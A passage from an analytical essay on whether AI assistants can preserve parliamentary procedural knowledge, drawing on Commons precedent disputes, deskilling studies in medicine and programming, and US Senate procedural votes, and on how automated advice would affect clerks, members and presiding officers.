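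He had also looked for precedents. In the previous 25 years or so, a member of another opposition party had twice moved an amendment on an opposition day, and a government backbencher had done so once. On one of these days the Official Opposition's member spoke before a minister, as in 2024. But the Government had not tabled an amendment on any of them.

A search could have found the standing order, the 1979 speech and probably the three earlier debates, and an assistant might then have answered that there was precedent for the Speaker's plan. The debates were poor precedents because they had no Government amendment. The assistant would have had to notice that absence, and Hansard is unlikely to mention an amendment that nobody tabled. A structured database of motions and amendments would handle this better than semantic search, but somebody would still have to realise that the difference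 mattered.

The precedents also show how a summary can overstate a convention. PoliticsHome's *Why parliamentary procedure matters* describes a convention in recent years that the Speaker would not select amendments from parties other than the Government. But Goldsmith described only what happens when there is a Government amendment, which leaves room for the earlier exceptions.

Hoyle had to judge whether giving the House a wider choice justified the risk to the SNP's vote. Evans points out that the choice could have been wider, because Hoyle did not select a Liberal Democrat amendment. Goldsmith's warning proved correct, and there was no straight vote on the SNP's words. Hoyle acknowledged that he had misjudged events. A March motion that 69 members eventually signed, UK Parliament's *Referral of matters of 21 February 2024 to the Committee of Privileges* (2024), described his selection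 as contrary to established precedent and called for an inquiry into whether anyone had put undue pressure on him. If anyone did, the pressure would not have been recorded in any source that an assistant could search.

Evans suggests that it would have been more logical to vote on the SNP's motion first, then on Labour's amendment and then on the Government's. He thinks this was not possible, because Standing Order No. 31 requires the question on the Government's amendment to be put "forthwith", though he notes that Bercow's reasoning from 2019 would have allowed it. An experienced clerk therefore knew of the most recent prominent ruling on "forthwith" and still did not think it had changed the rule. Software that gave the newest ruling the most weight would have advised that this order of votes was allowed.

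### Can software preserve procedural memory?

Caitlin Connally's article *Protecting parliamentary procedure* proposes that parliaments use AI to keep knowledge that would otherwise be lost when the people who hold it leave. A system would store standing orders, precedents and clerks' notes of their advice, analyse them together, and recommend what to do in a current situation. The article is theoretical and does not test a system. It appeared in *Parliament's Resilience in a Changing World*, a 2025 special issue of *Australasian Parliamentary Review*, and is not among the articles that the journal marks as double-blind reviewed.

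Connally uses "tacit knowledge" broadly. Her example is a clerk's interpretation of the standing orders when advising a member or presiding officer. She argues that such knowledge can become institutional memory if it is documented, but says that people now record it inconsistently, often only for their own use. Collins would call most of this knowledge relational, and Connally's case for documenting that kind is strong. A note from 1971 explaining what "forthwith" excluded, placed where members would find it, might have prevented much of the argument in 2019.

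Parliaments already record some of what clerks know without AI. After the Isle of Man's parliament took evidence remotely on the assisted dying bill, its Standing Orders Committee proposed rules based on the experience. Clerks have described their work in *The Table* since 1932, and the volumes up to 1987 are now online. Digitising the rest, which the editors hope to do when they have time, would be a modest first step.

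Sometimes the best remedy is to rewrite the rule. Evans would replace "forthwith" with "without amendment or debate", which would also let the House ban debate while allowing amendments. The clearer wording would help every reader, whether or not they use an assistant. He also thinks "forthwith" is used too widely, because it often prevents members from challenging the Government's timetable. A system that perfectly preserved the word's meaning would also preserve this imbalance between members and the Government. Connally raises a similar concern about precedents that grew out of unequal power.

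She also warns that these systems may erode tacit knowledge and make procedure "more mechanistic and less flexible". She does not support this with evidence from a parliament, and her article does not fully reconcile the warning with the proposal. One possible cause is that clerks who rely on the system get less practice, which the next section examines. Another is that the system can take a clerk's opinion on a single motion and present it years later as the rule. Duncan Smith's memory of the clerks' advice shows how easily the conditions attached to it get lost, even without software.

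Recording advice may also change what clerks are willing to write. Advice to the Speaker is private, and Connally recognises that a store of confidential advice would attract hackers. A clerk who expected members or journalists to read a note one day would probably leave out doubts and political context, which may be what a successor most needs. Parliaments could restrict access to the notes, but then an assistant open to all members could not use them.

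So her proposal seems sound for explanations, background and reasons, provided each note states what would change the advice. It is much weaker as a way to produce recommendations during a sitting.

| What a clerk may know | Where it is now | What a written note would add |
|---|---|---|
| "Forthwith" excludes amendments | Erskine May and scattered older texts | Almost everything a reader needs |
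| Why the Table Office gave certain advice | Mostly in people's memories | A lot, if it includes the circumstances |
| Why three opposition-day precedents differ from a new case | In the records, partly as something missing | A lot, once somebody has made the comparison |
| What a member is trying to achieve | In a conversation | Little, because the next member will want something else |
| Whether the House will accept a departure from practice | Unknown until members react | Little, because each reaction can change the answer |

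### What models might learn from cases

The last two rows of the table seem to describe knowledge that is hard to record. That is no longer a good reason to think software cannot acquire it. Programmers once had to state a rule before a machine could follow it, and they still do for a rule model, but machine learning does not require this. Software now recognises faces, Polanyi's example, after training on large numbers of pictures, although nobody wrote down how people do it.

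Language models are a harder case for Collins. He thought people become fluent in a language by living among its speakers, but these models became fluent by training on text. They may have picked up a good deal of unwritten procedural practice in the same way. A model trained on thousands of debates might predict fairly well when members will object, even if no manual describes it. It could also ask a member, "What are you hoping to achieve?", and make sensible use of the reply. Clerks' inability to explain a skill therefore no longer shows that a machine cannot learn it.

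A model does need examples, however, and the most useful ones are far scarcer than photographs of faces. Goldsmith found three loosely similar opposition days in about 25 years. Most advice is oral or private, and advice that a member takes may leave no trace in Hansard. Published letters would give a distorted picture because, under the arrangement that Hoyle set up in January 2020, the Clerk places a note in the Library only when he considers a decision a substantial breach of standing orders or a departure from long-established conventions. A model trained on such notes would learn only from serious disagreements, and not from the occasions when a Speaker heeded a private warning and changed a planned decision.

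It is also unclear what the model should learn to predict. If trained on every public record up to the morning of 9 January 2019, it would probably have predicted that the Speaker would reject Grieve's amendment. That prediction would have been wrong, although it followed established practice. The model would probably have made the same kind of mistake in February 2024. Developers could train it to predict rulings or to imitate clerks' advice. The two would mostly agree in ordinary cases, but they would differ in the disputes where members most need help.

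Even a correct prediction is different from advice. A clerk who expected a Speaker to break with a convention would still have a duty to explain the convention and what might follow, as Goldsmith did. If the Speaker went ahead and members accepted it, practice might change, and the older examples would become less reliable. If members objected, as in 2024, the convention might become stronger. The model's advice would need to reflect which had happened, and the clerks themselves might disagree about that for some time.

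Comparing models' advice with clerks' advice could show how much clerks know that the written record lacks, provided that several clerks advised independently on the same new cases. The cases would have to include some background that a clerk would normally know, such as who had tabled what and why. The disputes of 2019 and 2024 would make poor test cases because both are almost certainly in current models' training data.

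## How using the tools affects clerks' skills and training

Comparing a model's advice with clerks' advice only works if some clerks can advise without the model. Clerks learn to do this mostly on the job. A junior clerk searches for precedents and drafts advice, and a senior colleague corrects the draft. A procedural assistant can search and draft in seconds, so a trainee who relies on it gets less practice at both. Eventually the office may have few people left who can tell when the assistant is wrong. This is a form of deskilling, in which people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have given them practice.

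Trainees learn partly by searching inefficiently. A trainee who looked up the same-question rule by hand would probably come across the separate rule for bills and an old standing order on adjournment motions. Neither would help with the question at hand, but the trainee would know that they exist and might remember one two years later. An ideal search tool would return only the passages the question needs, so the trainee would get a better answer but learn less from the search.

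How much practice clerks lose by using a tool depends on what it returns. The House of Commons' feature for repeated questions does part of the search but leaves the judgement to staff. A chatbot that answers in prose, like the one in the Australian House of Representatives, can also do the interpretation and drafting.

A tool could also improve clerks' skills. It might give a new clerk answers that would otherwise take years to learn, at times when no senior colleague is free to help. If it handled the routine questions, clerks could spend more time on difficult ones, which probably teach them more. But an office might fill that time with more routine work, as seems likely in the Table Office.

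An automated assistant may improve a trainee's work while she uses it but leave her no better, or even worse, at doing the work alone. A fair test therefore has to measure performance both with the tool and without it.

How much the loss would matter is also debatable. Few people regret that clerks no longer need to count 40 days on a paper calendar. If assistants became reliably better than clerks, a parliament might reasonably let some other skills go too. But even counting days occasionally requires an expert, because somebody has to notice that the method in Erskine May differs from the official calculator's for instruments laid before the Commons alone. In disputes like those of 2019 and 2024, there may be no agreed answer against which to judge an assistant's reliability.

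A parliament that let these skills lapse would also struggle to hire people who have them. In *From AI Use Cases to AI Transformation*, Albin (2026), Deputy Secretary General of the German Bundestag, explains that the Bundestag has to develop its own AI experts because it cannot simply hire them. This applies even more to experts in the procedure of a single chamber.

### Retirements and new staff

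Parliaments have started to discuss the problem. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the summary of the May meeting in Rome, records a concern that AI is automating tasks that "previously formed the backbone of junior staff development". It raises the question of how new staff will acquire the procedural fluency that used to come from years of hands-on practice. The summary gives no example of a parliament where this has already become a problem. Its recommendations call for training in AI but do not address training in procedure.

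It is too early for much evidence from parliaments themselves. Gibraltar's search tool and the Commons' feature for repeated questions both came into use in spring 2026, and a clerk's training takes years.

The same summary describes a problem that can arise much sooner. Two weeks before the meeting, a supplier switched off the model one parliament was using, and the parliament had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. The IPU treats this as a lesson about dependence on suppliers. Losing a procedural assistant this way would also test clerks' skills, since they would have to judge whether the new model's answers were correct, and perhaps work without one until it was ready.

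Parliaments were losing expertise long before they had these tools. In October 2025 the secretaries general, who head parliaments' administrations, discussed the retirement of long-serving staff. The minutes are in *Constitutional & Parliamentary Information*, the review of their international association, the ASGP. Jaime Matias explained that staff of Mozambique's parliament must retire at 60 and that the law allows only one new hire for every three vacancies. The parliament therefore tries to train its staff so that "everyone is capable of doing everything". It can also rehire retirees on contract, and its group of 48 retirees had recently met younger staff to advise them.

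Sarah Davies, of the UK House of Commons, said that officials who had held a senior role for more than five years often left a huge gap when they retired. The Commons tries to ensure that nobody holds its most senior posts for longer than that, so that somebody else in the organisation will have done the job. Najib El Khadi described the guides that Morocco's parliament writes about its own operations, and wondered whether each official should have an assistant who is learning the role.

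The presentations on Libya and Mozambique did not mention AI, but the staffing problem is relevant to its use. A parliament that can fill only one vacancy in three has a strong reason to use an AI assistant in place of a trainee, and it will have fewer experienced people to check the assistant's answers.

Before the 2022 election, the Clerk of Victoria's Legislative Council and several long-serving members announced their retirement. *Protecting parliamentary procedure* puts their combined expertise at over 100 years, but that total includes the members, so it does not measure how much expertise the Council's staff lost. The election then brought in 20 new members. The article does not identify any mistake that followed, so Victoria illustrates a risk rather than actual harm.

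Ken Coghill, a former Speaker of Victoria's Legislative Assembly, found in 2012 that procedure made up 78.5% of the content of parliamentarians' training. Clerks do much of this teaching, so if they lose skills, members will probably learn less. *Protecting parliamentary procedure* expresses hope that AI can help to teach new members, but it also cites the journalist Laura Tingle, who argued in 2015 that technology works against institutional memory because individuals have less need to build up their own knowledge.

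### Borrowed evidence: doctors looking for polyps

There appear to be no studies that measure clerks' skills before and after they start using an assistant. The best available evidence comes from medicine, programming and customer support, and it should be applied to clerks with care because these jobs differ from clerking in important ways.

The most cited study on deskilling is about colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

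*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI software was introduced. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

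This is a large drop for three months, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised experiment. The review points out that a change in the patients, the season or some other trend may explain the result. It found no other direct evidence on the question.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they don't need a laboratory result.

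The seven less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Their patients in the final phase were older and more often had symptoms, and after adjustment the difference between the first and last phases nearly disappeared, with an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change. The six experienced doctors hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The researchers had expected the less experienced doctors to learn from the AI, but it measurably helped them only while they had it.

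The two results may be compatible. Doctors in Poland were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, whereas doctors in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors have to work without AI again. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI, which could explain such a loss.

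The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Everybody went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over time could have hidden a loss of skill. Still, the trial's confidence intervals exclude an effect as large as the Polish one, at least on the measure it used.

The Polish situation is closer to that of a parliament, where clerks would normally use an assistant but would sometimes have to manage without it, such as during a sitting. Looking for polyps is similar to checking parliamentary questions, because both involve searching many similar cases for something that is easy to miss. It is a poor match for advising a member on an unusual amendment, where a clerk may have to choose between two defensible readings of a rule rather than find something that is there. The Polish doctors were also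 all experienced, so their results cannot show how AI affects people who are still learning.

### Borrowed evidence: programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Their 52 participants all used the programming language Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

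The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment on learning. The AI group was slightly faster, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

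More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although InfoQ calls them "mostly junior". They were skilled people learning something unfamiliar, like an experienced clerk who moves from a committee to the Table Office. A parliament that limits how long officials stay in one post will have many such clerks.

The researchers also watched recordings of how people in the AI group had worked, and sorted them into six patterns.

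| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
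| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as, or better than, those who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes a supervised test of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among participants who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, assistance improved participants' immediate work but lowered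 their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In a third experiment, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what the writers learned.

These results are mixed on whether AI helps or harms learning overall, but fairly consistent on which habits go with learning. If this holds for clerks, a trainee would learn more by asking an AI assistant why "forthwith" excludes amendments than by asking whether members can amend a particular motion.

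Learning a programming library is like learning parliamentary procedure in that both involve an unfamiliar system of rules, and programmers and clerks both have to spot errors in work they did not write. But the experiment lasted about an hour and participants were told to finish as fast as possible, whereas clerks learn over years. Programmers also get quick feedback, because a faulty program often stops with an error message, while bad procedural advice may go unnoticed unless somebody objects. A trainee clerk who works without AI therefore also needs a colleague to point out mistakes, or may learn very little from the practice.

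The assistant in this experiment ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes, so they would probably save people more time, but people would also have fewer errors to find and fix, which might further reduce what they learn.

### Borrowed evidence: customer-support agents

The best-known evidence that AI can give novices some of the knowledge of experts comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

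The assistant sometimes failed, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the AI were still more productive than before they got it, which suggests that they had learned something from its suggestions. The outages came without warning, so agents could not have saved their easy cases for them.

The result differs from Shen and Tamkin's, perhaps because the work was different. Support agents deal with similar problems many times, so they may remember a good suggestion the next time they need it. The programmers in the experiment met each problem only once and had no reason to remember the solution after the quiz. Some parts of a clerk's job are as repetitive as support work, such as advising on the wording of petitions or written questions, and a new clerk might well learn these from an assistant's suggestions, but unusual disputes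 may come up only once in a career.

Clerks would also have less to learn from an assistant than the support agents did. The evidence from the support agents is consistent with the AI having spread the best agents' methods to the others. A support firm has transcripts of its best agents at work and a record of whether each problem was solved. Clerks' advice mostly leaves no such record, and it rarely has a clear result that shows whether it was good. An assistant that has only the standing orders and the manual cannot spread the best clerks' methods.

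Later research has qualified the finding. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports that AI improved interactions with customers but not the rate at which their problems were resolved, and that it disrupted the work of the top performers. Shen and Tamkin mention two studies in which people's gains did not last without AI. In one, consultants without technical training could do technical work only while they had AI, which the researchers compared to an exoskeleton.

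In an experiment with small businesses in Kenya, advice from GPT-4 improved the results of owners who were already doing well and worsened those of owners who were doing badly. Procedural advice may resemble this more than it resembles customer support. A support agent can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, but an owner has to decide which advice suits the business, and a new clerk has to decide which precedent suits the case. If novices lack that judgement, the assistant may not help them much.

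### Keeping clerks in practice

The simplest remedy is for clerks to do some of their work without the assistant. The colonoscopy studies suggest that the amount matters. The Polish doctors were still doing many examinations without AI when their detection rate fell, so if AI caused the fall, working without it some of the time did not prevent it. An instruction to work unaided may also have little effect. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and in the next, despite an explicit warning, about 25% still did. These were paid online workers, but a clerk with a hundred questions to check would also be tempted. Exercises that leave no time to consult a tool would work better. In a mock sitting, for example, a trainee could have ten seconds to advise the chair on a point of order, then discuss the answer with a senior clerk.

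Trainees can also answer a question before they consult the assistant. The trainee would write down the advice, its sources and any fact that would change it, then compare this with the assistant's answer and discuss the differences with a senior clerk. This can reveal both rulings the trainee didn't know about and errors by the assistant. Answering first may also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. However, the experiments described here did not test this order of work, and the two programmers with the best scores had the AI go first. Answering first is also slow, so a busy office could do it only for a sample of questions.

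Another approach is to let only experts use the tools. Christoph Konrath, who heads a research and support department in Austria's parliament, wrote after a webinar in April 2026 that its staff regularly test AI tools and use the results to explain why many of them suit only people with a high level of expertise. The IPU's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026) includes his written answer and adds that more than two thirds of the staff have completed basic AI training, which covers what AI can do, the law and responsible use. This training would help a clerk distrust a fluent answer, but the clerk would still need to know procedure to see what was wrong with it.

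Pedersen and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for colonoscopy, giving trainees priority because trainees gain the most. The recommendations may differ because of what the tools produce. The colonoscopy software draws a box around a spot, and even a trainee can judge the spot by looking at it. A prose answer is harder for a beginner to check, because it may leave out an exception the beginner has never heard of. Parliaments could therefore give trainees a version that returns the relevant sources, and perhaps a hint about where to look, but leaves trainees to read the sources and draw the conclusion themselves.

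Apprenticeship is the traditional remedy, and the secretaries general described several forms of it. Pairing each official with a successor, as El Khadi suggested, would probably pass on the most knowledge, but it means paying two people for one post, which Mozambique's hiring rule would make very difficult. Retired clerks cost less and remember how past disputes went, though their knowledge of the rules will gradually go out of date. The Commons' five-year limit spreads experience among more people but gives them less time in each post. New arrivals also have to learn quickly, and they are most likely to lean on an assistant during that period.

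Recording the reasons for advice would preserve some of what clerks know, and trainees can also learn by writing the notes. A trainee who has to explain why three precedents do not apply must work out the differences between them. If an automated assistant writes the note and the trainee only approves it, the office gets its record but the trainee misses most of the exercise. The same choice arises with any work an assistant can draft, so managers would need to decide which tasks to keep for training even though a machine could do them faster.

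Parliaments could also test whether their own staff are losing skills. The Commons Table Office would be a good place to start, because it handles hundreds of questions a day and a missed duplicate does little harm. On randomly chosen days, staff could check new questions without the similarity feature. The office could then run the feature on the same questions, have a clerk confirm the matches, and calculate the share that staff had missed. If that share rose over a year or two while the volume of questions stayed about the same, that would suggest deskilling. The office would need to take the first measurements soon, because most of the staff who check questions today learned to do it before the feature existed.

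## How automated advice affects members, clerks and the chair

Clerks also stay in practice because members keep asking them questions. If members can ask a procedural assistant or a commercial chatbot instead, some of those questions will never reach a clerk. Members then depend less on clerks, but clerks know less about what members are planning and may have to correct advice they did not give.

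Researchers have barely begun to study these effects. In 2026 Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto, of the universities of Oxford and Bologna, invited papers on how AI changes clerks' roles and the balance of power inside parliaments. They expect the first papers to appear in early 2028. Until then, the best guide is current practice in procedural advice, including disputes that did not involve software.

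### What members gain

Governments have whips and staff who plan parliamentary business every day, while a new or independent member may have only a small office. Clerks advise all members impartially, but a member has to know what to ask. A member who has never heard of a Business of the House motion will not ask a clerk how to amend one. An automated assistant can explain the term at any hour, and again in simpler words, without taking up an official's time.

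Opposition members could use an assistant to prepare a challenge. A member who expects the Government to bring back a motion that the House rejected a month earlier could use it to collect the rulings on repeated motions, find out which changes Speakers have accepted as making a motion new, and see the strongest reply to the objection. The member might then raise a well-supported point of order, or drop a weak one. A clerk would help with all of this, but could not do so for fifty members on the evening before a debate.

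Members can also put questions to an automated assistant in private. Clerks already keep confidences, so the main benefit is probably that nobody sees a member ask a basic question. Secrecy is a weaker argument for using an assistant, because it depends on who can read the assistant's records. A member who types a plan into a public chatbot shares it with the company that runs it. According to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and their staff already draft speeches, questions and amendments with AI, and the Parliament is building its own platform to stop them pasting draft laws into public tools. An in-house tool keeps the text inside the institution, but its logs could still show which rulings each party looked up before a difficult debate.

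Members who can prepare more easily will probably raise more challenges. Some challenges will prevent errors by the chair. Others will mainly use up time, because an assistant can suggest delaying tactics as easily as good objections.

### Wrong answers and the work of correcting them

In November 2026 Politico reported that Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Secretary-General of the European Parliament, had described an MEP who asked an AI tool for legal advice and received a wrong answer. He said the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. The Italian news agency AGI summarised the Politico report in *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026), where Chiocchetti names the tool as ChatGPT. TechCentral.ie gives a similar account in English.

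The MEP wanted legal rather than procedural advice, so the incident is evidence of how long a correction can take, but not of how well chatbots know standing orders. Neither summary gives the question, the version of ChatGPT or the number of lawyers involved, and Chiocchetti told the story shortly before proposing new guidelines on AI. But it is easy to believe that correcting the answer took much longer than getting it, since the MEP probably got it in under a minute.

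Correcting a wrong answer can take a long time because it often means proving that something does not exist. If an assistant claims that a Speaker once allowed a certain kind of amendment, one page of Hansard would confirm it, but a clerk who doubts the claim may have to search decades of debates. If the assistant gives a date and a column number, the clerk can check the claim in minutes. Officials of the European Parliament have also noticed a surge in amendments written with AI, some of which cite laws that do not exist. Someone has to check all of these citations, although each check may be quick.

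Official tools make mistakes too. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained documents about the chatbot for the European Parliament's archives. Its *How not to deploy generative AI* reports that in the Parliament's own test of thirty questions in French, the model named Robert Schuman, instead of Walter Hallstein, as the first President of the European Commission. Newer models are less likely to get such a well-known fact wrong, but members may check an answer less carefully if it comes from their own parliament.

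Even an accurate assistant could add to clerks' work. Suppose, with invented figures, that clerks answer 20 procedural questions a day at 15 minutes each, which takes five hours. Members then get an assistant that is right 95% of the time. They now bring the clerks only four questions a day, which takes one hour, but they ask the assistant 100 because asking is so easy. Five of its answers are wrong. If each takes an hour to correct, the clerks' total rises from five hours to six. If the assistant cites its sources and each correction takes 15 minutes, the total falls to two and a quarter hours. The difference would matter in an office such as the Commons Table Office, where question volumes have already roughly doubled.

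This calculation assumes that clerks hear about every wrong answer. A member who wrongly believes that a motion is in order will find out when they try to table it, but one who wrongly believes that it is out of order will probably drop it, and nobody will notice the mistake. A parliament that judged its assistant by complaints would therefore miss many of the errors that led members to drop motions they could have tabled.

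### What clerks no longer hear

A clerk who answers a question often learns the member's aim and can suggest a better way to achieve it. A well-designed assistant could also ask about the aim, but the clerk would not learn it.

Consulting a clerk also gives the clerk advance warning. If a member mentions at noon that she plans to object to a motion that afternoon, the clerk can look up the rulings and brief the Speaker before the sitting. If she has prepared alone with an automated assistant, the Speaker may first hear the objection in the chamber, and the clerk may have only seconds to advise. The member also loses the chance to settle the matter quietly by changing a few words. A parliament could reduce these problems by asking members to show a clerk the assistant's answer before they rely on it in a debate, though members who want to surprise the other side may refuse.

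In the US Senate, the exchange with the adviser can resemble a court hearing. During a dispute in 2025, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said that both parties had gone before the parliamentarian, filed their arguments and received a decision (Congressional Record, 2025). Both sides therefore got an answer to the same question. If they had consulted an automated assistant privately, each side would have described the dispute in its own terms and might have received an answer that suited it.

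Clerks also learn from members' questions which rules confuse people. If ten new members misunderstand the same standing order in a week, the office can write a note about it. A parliament could give its clerks an anonymous summary of the questions members ask an automated assistant, although in a small chamber a question's subject alone might identify the member who asked it.

### Precedent by majority

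A simple way for an assistant to advise the chair would be to find all the similar rulings and recommend whatever most of them decided. This could entrench old practice. Suppose earlier Speakers had ruled on a point ten times, six times for one reading and four times against it. If later Speakers follow the assistant's recommendation k times, the share of rulings for the majority reading becomes

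(6 + k) / (10 + k)

The share of rulings that follow the majority reading rises from 60% to 80% after ten more rulings, and to 90% after thirty. The reading now looks much safer, but the later rulings mostly reflect how often Speakers followed the assistant, and nobody has reconsidered the arguments for it.

Even without software, the US Senate's parliamentarian bases advice on how presiding officers decided similar questions before, and new rulings guide later ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). But a human adviser can tell the chair that an old ruling rested on a reason that no longer applies, and a clerk gives this advice privately. If every member can get the same count of past rulings, a Speaker who departs from most of them will face opponents who can all cite that count. That might have deterred Speaker Bercow from departing from precedent in January 2019,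 which his critics would have welcomed. It might equally deter a Speaker from dropping a practice that has become unfair to small parties.

Counting precedents can also produce the wrong answer, because they do not all have the same weight. The Senate's collection of precedents, *Riddick's Senate Procedure*, marks some of these differences in its footnotes. The Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* explains that a footnote beginning with "see" or "see also" refers to the chair's reply to a senator's question, while one without these words refers to a ruling or a decision by vote. If a developer removed the footnotes when preparing the text for search, the assistant would treat replies and formal decisions alike. The Senate can also vote to table an appeal against a ruling, which defeats the appeal without a direct vote on it. Tabling an appeal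 does not itself establish a precedent, although it may have some value as one if it leaves the ruling standing.

Consistency does have the great advantage of restraining a partisan chair. Suppose a Speaker refuses an opposition amendment after accepting a very similar one from the Government a month earlier. A clerk may point this out in private, but not normally in public. With an assistant, an opposition member could find the earlier ruling within minutes and read it out. The Speaker could still argue that the two cases differ, but would have to explain how.

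An assistant could offer this protection without recommending the majority view. It could list the rulings on each side with their dates and reasons, and show when the chamber itself last changed the practice. A Speaker who wanted to depart from the older rulings could then address the reasons for them instead of arguing against a percentage.

### Advice and votes in the US Senate

The clearest recent examples of politicians acting against procedural advice come from the US Senate, though none involved an AI assistant. In May 2025 Republicans wanted to cancel waivers that let California set its own vehicle emissions standards. The Congressional Review Act (CRA) gives Congress a fast way to overturn a federal agency's rule, with only a simple majority needed in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster (a minority's use of debate to block a vote).

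The dispute was about whether a waiver was a "rule". Reynolds explains in *The Senate’s Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 2023 that an earlier waiver decision was not a rule. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless submitted three such decisions to Congress as rules. GAO said its earlier reasoning still applied. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, deferred to GAO, as she usually does, and advised that the fast procedure was not available.

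The majority leader, John Thune, had the votes to overrule this advice, but some of his own senators did not want to do so openly, so on 21 May he raised two points of order instead. The CRA waives all points of order against such a resolution, so the first was that points of order were allowed, which he based on a conflict between parts of the Act. The presiding officer, Shelley Moore Capito, did not rule on it. She said the Senate had not considered the question before and put it to a vote, which Thune won by 51 to 46. The second was that resolutions on anything an agency had submitted as a rule qualified for the fast procedure if they met the Act's other requirements. Capito put this to a vote too, and he won by the same margin. The next day the Senate voted 51 to 44 to overturn California's electric-vehicle mandate, according to NOTUS's *Senate Overturns California’s Electric Vehicle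 Mandate in Defiance of Parliamentarian*.

Senators disagreed about whether they had overruled MacDonough. Roll Call's *Senate sidesteps parliamentarian, widens reach of CRA* (2025) reports ten procedural votes that day and quotes Susan Collins, a Republican, who told reporters that she had not wanted to vote to overturn the parliamentarian and that the leader had found another approach "with help from a lot of experts". A good assistant might help a small party without such experts to devise a similar sequence of votes, or to anticipate one.

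Thune argued that the Senate faced a new situation and should decide for itself. He cited a case from the previous year in which the chair had also asked the Senate to vote on whether a resolution qualified for a fast procedure, that time under the war powers law. The Congressional Research Service says a presiding officer is most likely to submit a question to the Senate if it has not arisen before and no rule or precedent covers it.

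*Recap and Implications of Senate Republicans Going Nuclear on the CRA* (Padilla, 2025), a memo by a Democratic senator from California, rejects the comparison. The parliamentarian had declined to decide the war powers case because the answer depended on facts about hostilities, but she had given an answer in the California case. The memo is partisan, but the distinction matters. A search could easily have missed it because the two votes look alike in the record and MacDonough gave her advice privately to the leaders' offices. Her advice entered the record because the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked the chair to confirm it.

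In September 2025 the Senate overruled the chair. Thune wanted a simple majority to be enough to end debate on a group of nominees, and the chair ruled against him. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, records that the Senate voted 53 to 45 against sustaining the ruling. The change did not cover Cabinet members or judges. Axios' *Senate GOP invokes "nuclear option" to confirm batches of Trump nominees* (2025) describes the vote as party-line. By May 2026 the Senate was about to reach 301 civilian nominees confirmed in groups, more than 60% of the civilian total for President Trump's second term, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Republicans Will Once Again Overcome Democrats’ Nominations Blockade* (2026).

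An assistant that followed the majority of past rulings would have given the wrong answer the morning after either vote. As CRS explains, a Senate decision to overrule the chair itself becomes a guiding precedent, so one vote can displace a long line of rulings. The assistant would need to record the date the rule changed and that the earlier advice had been right until then.

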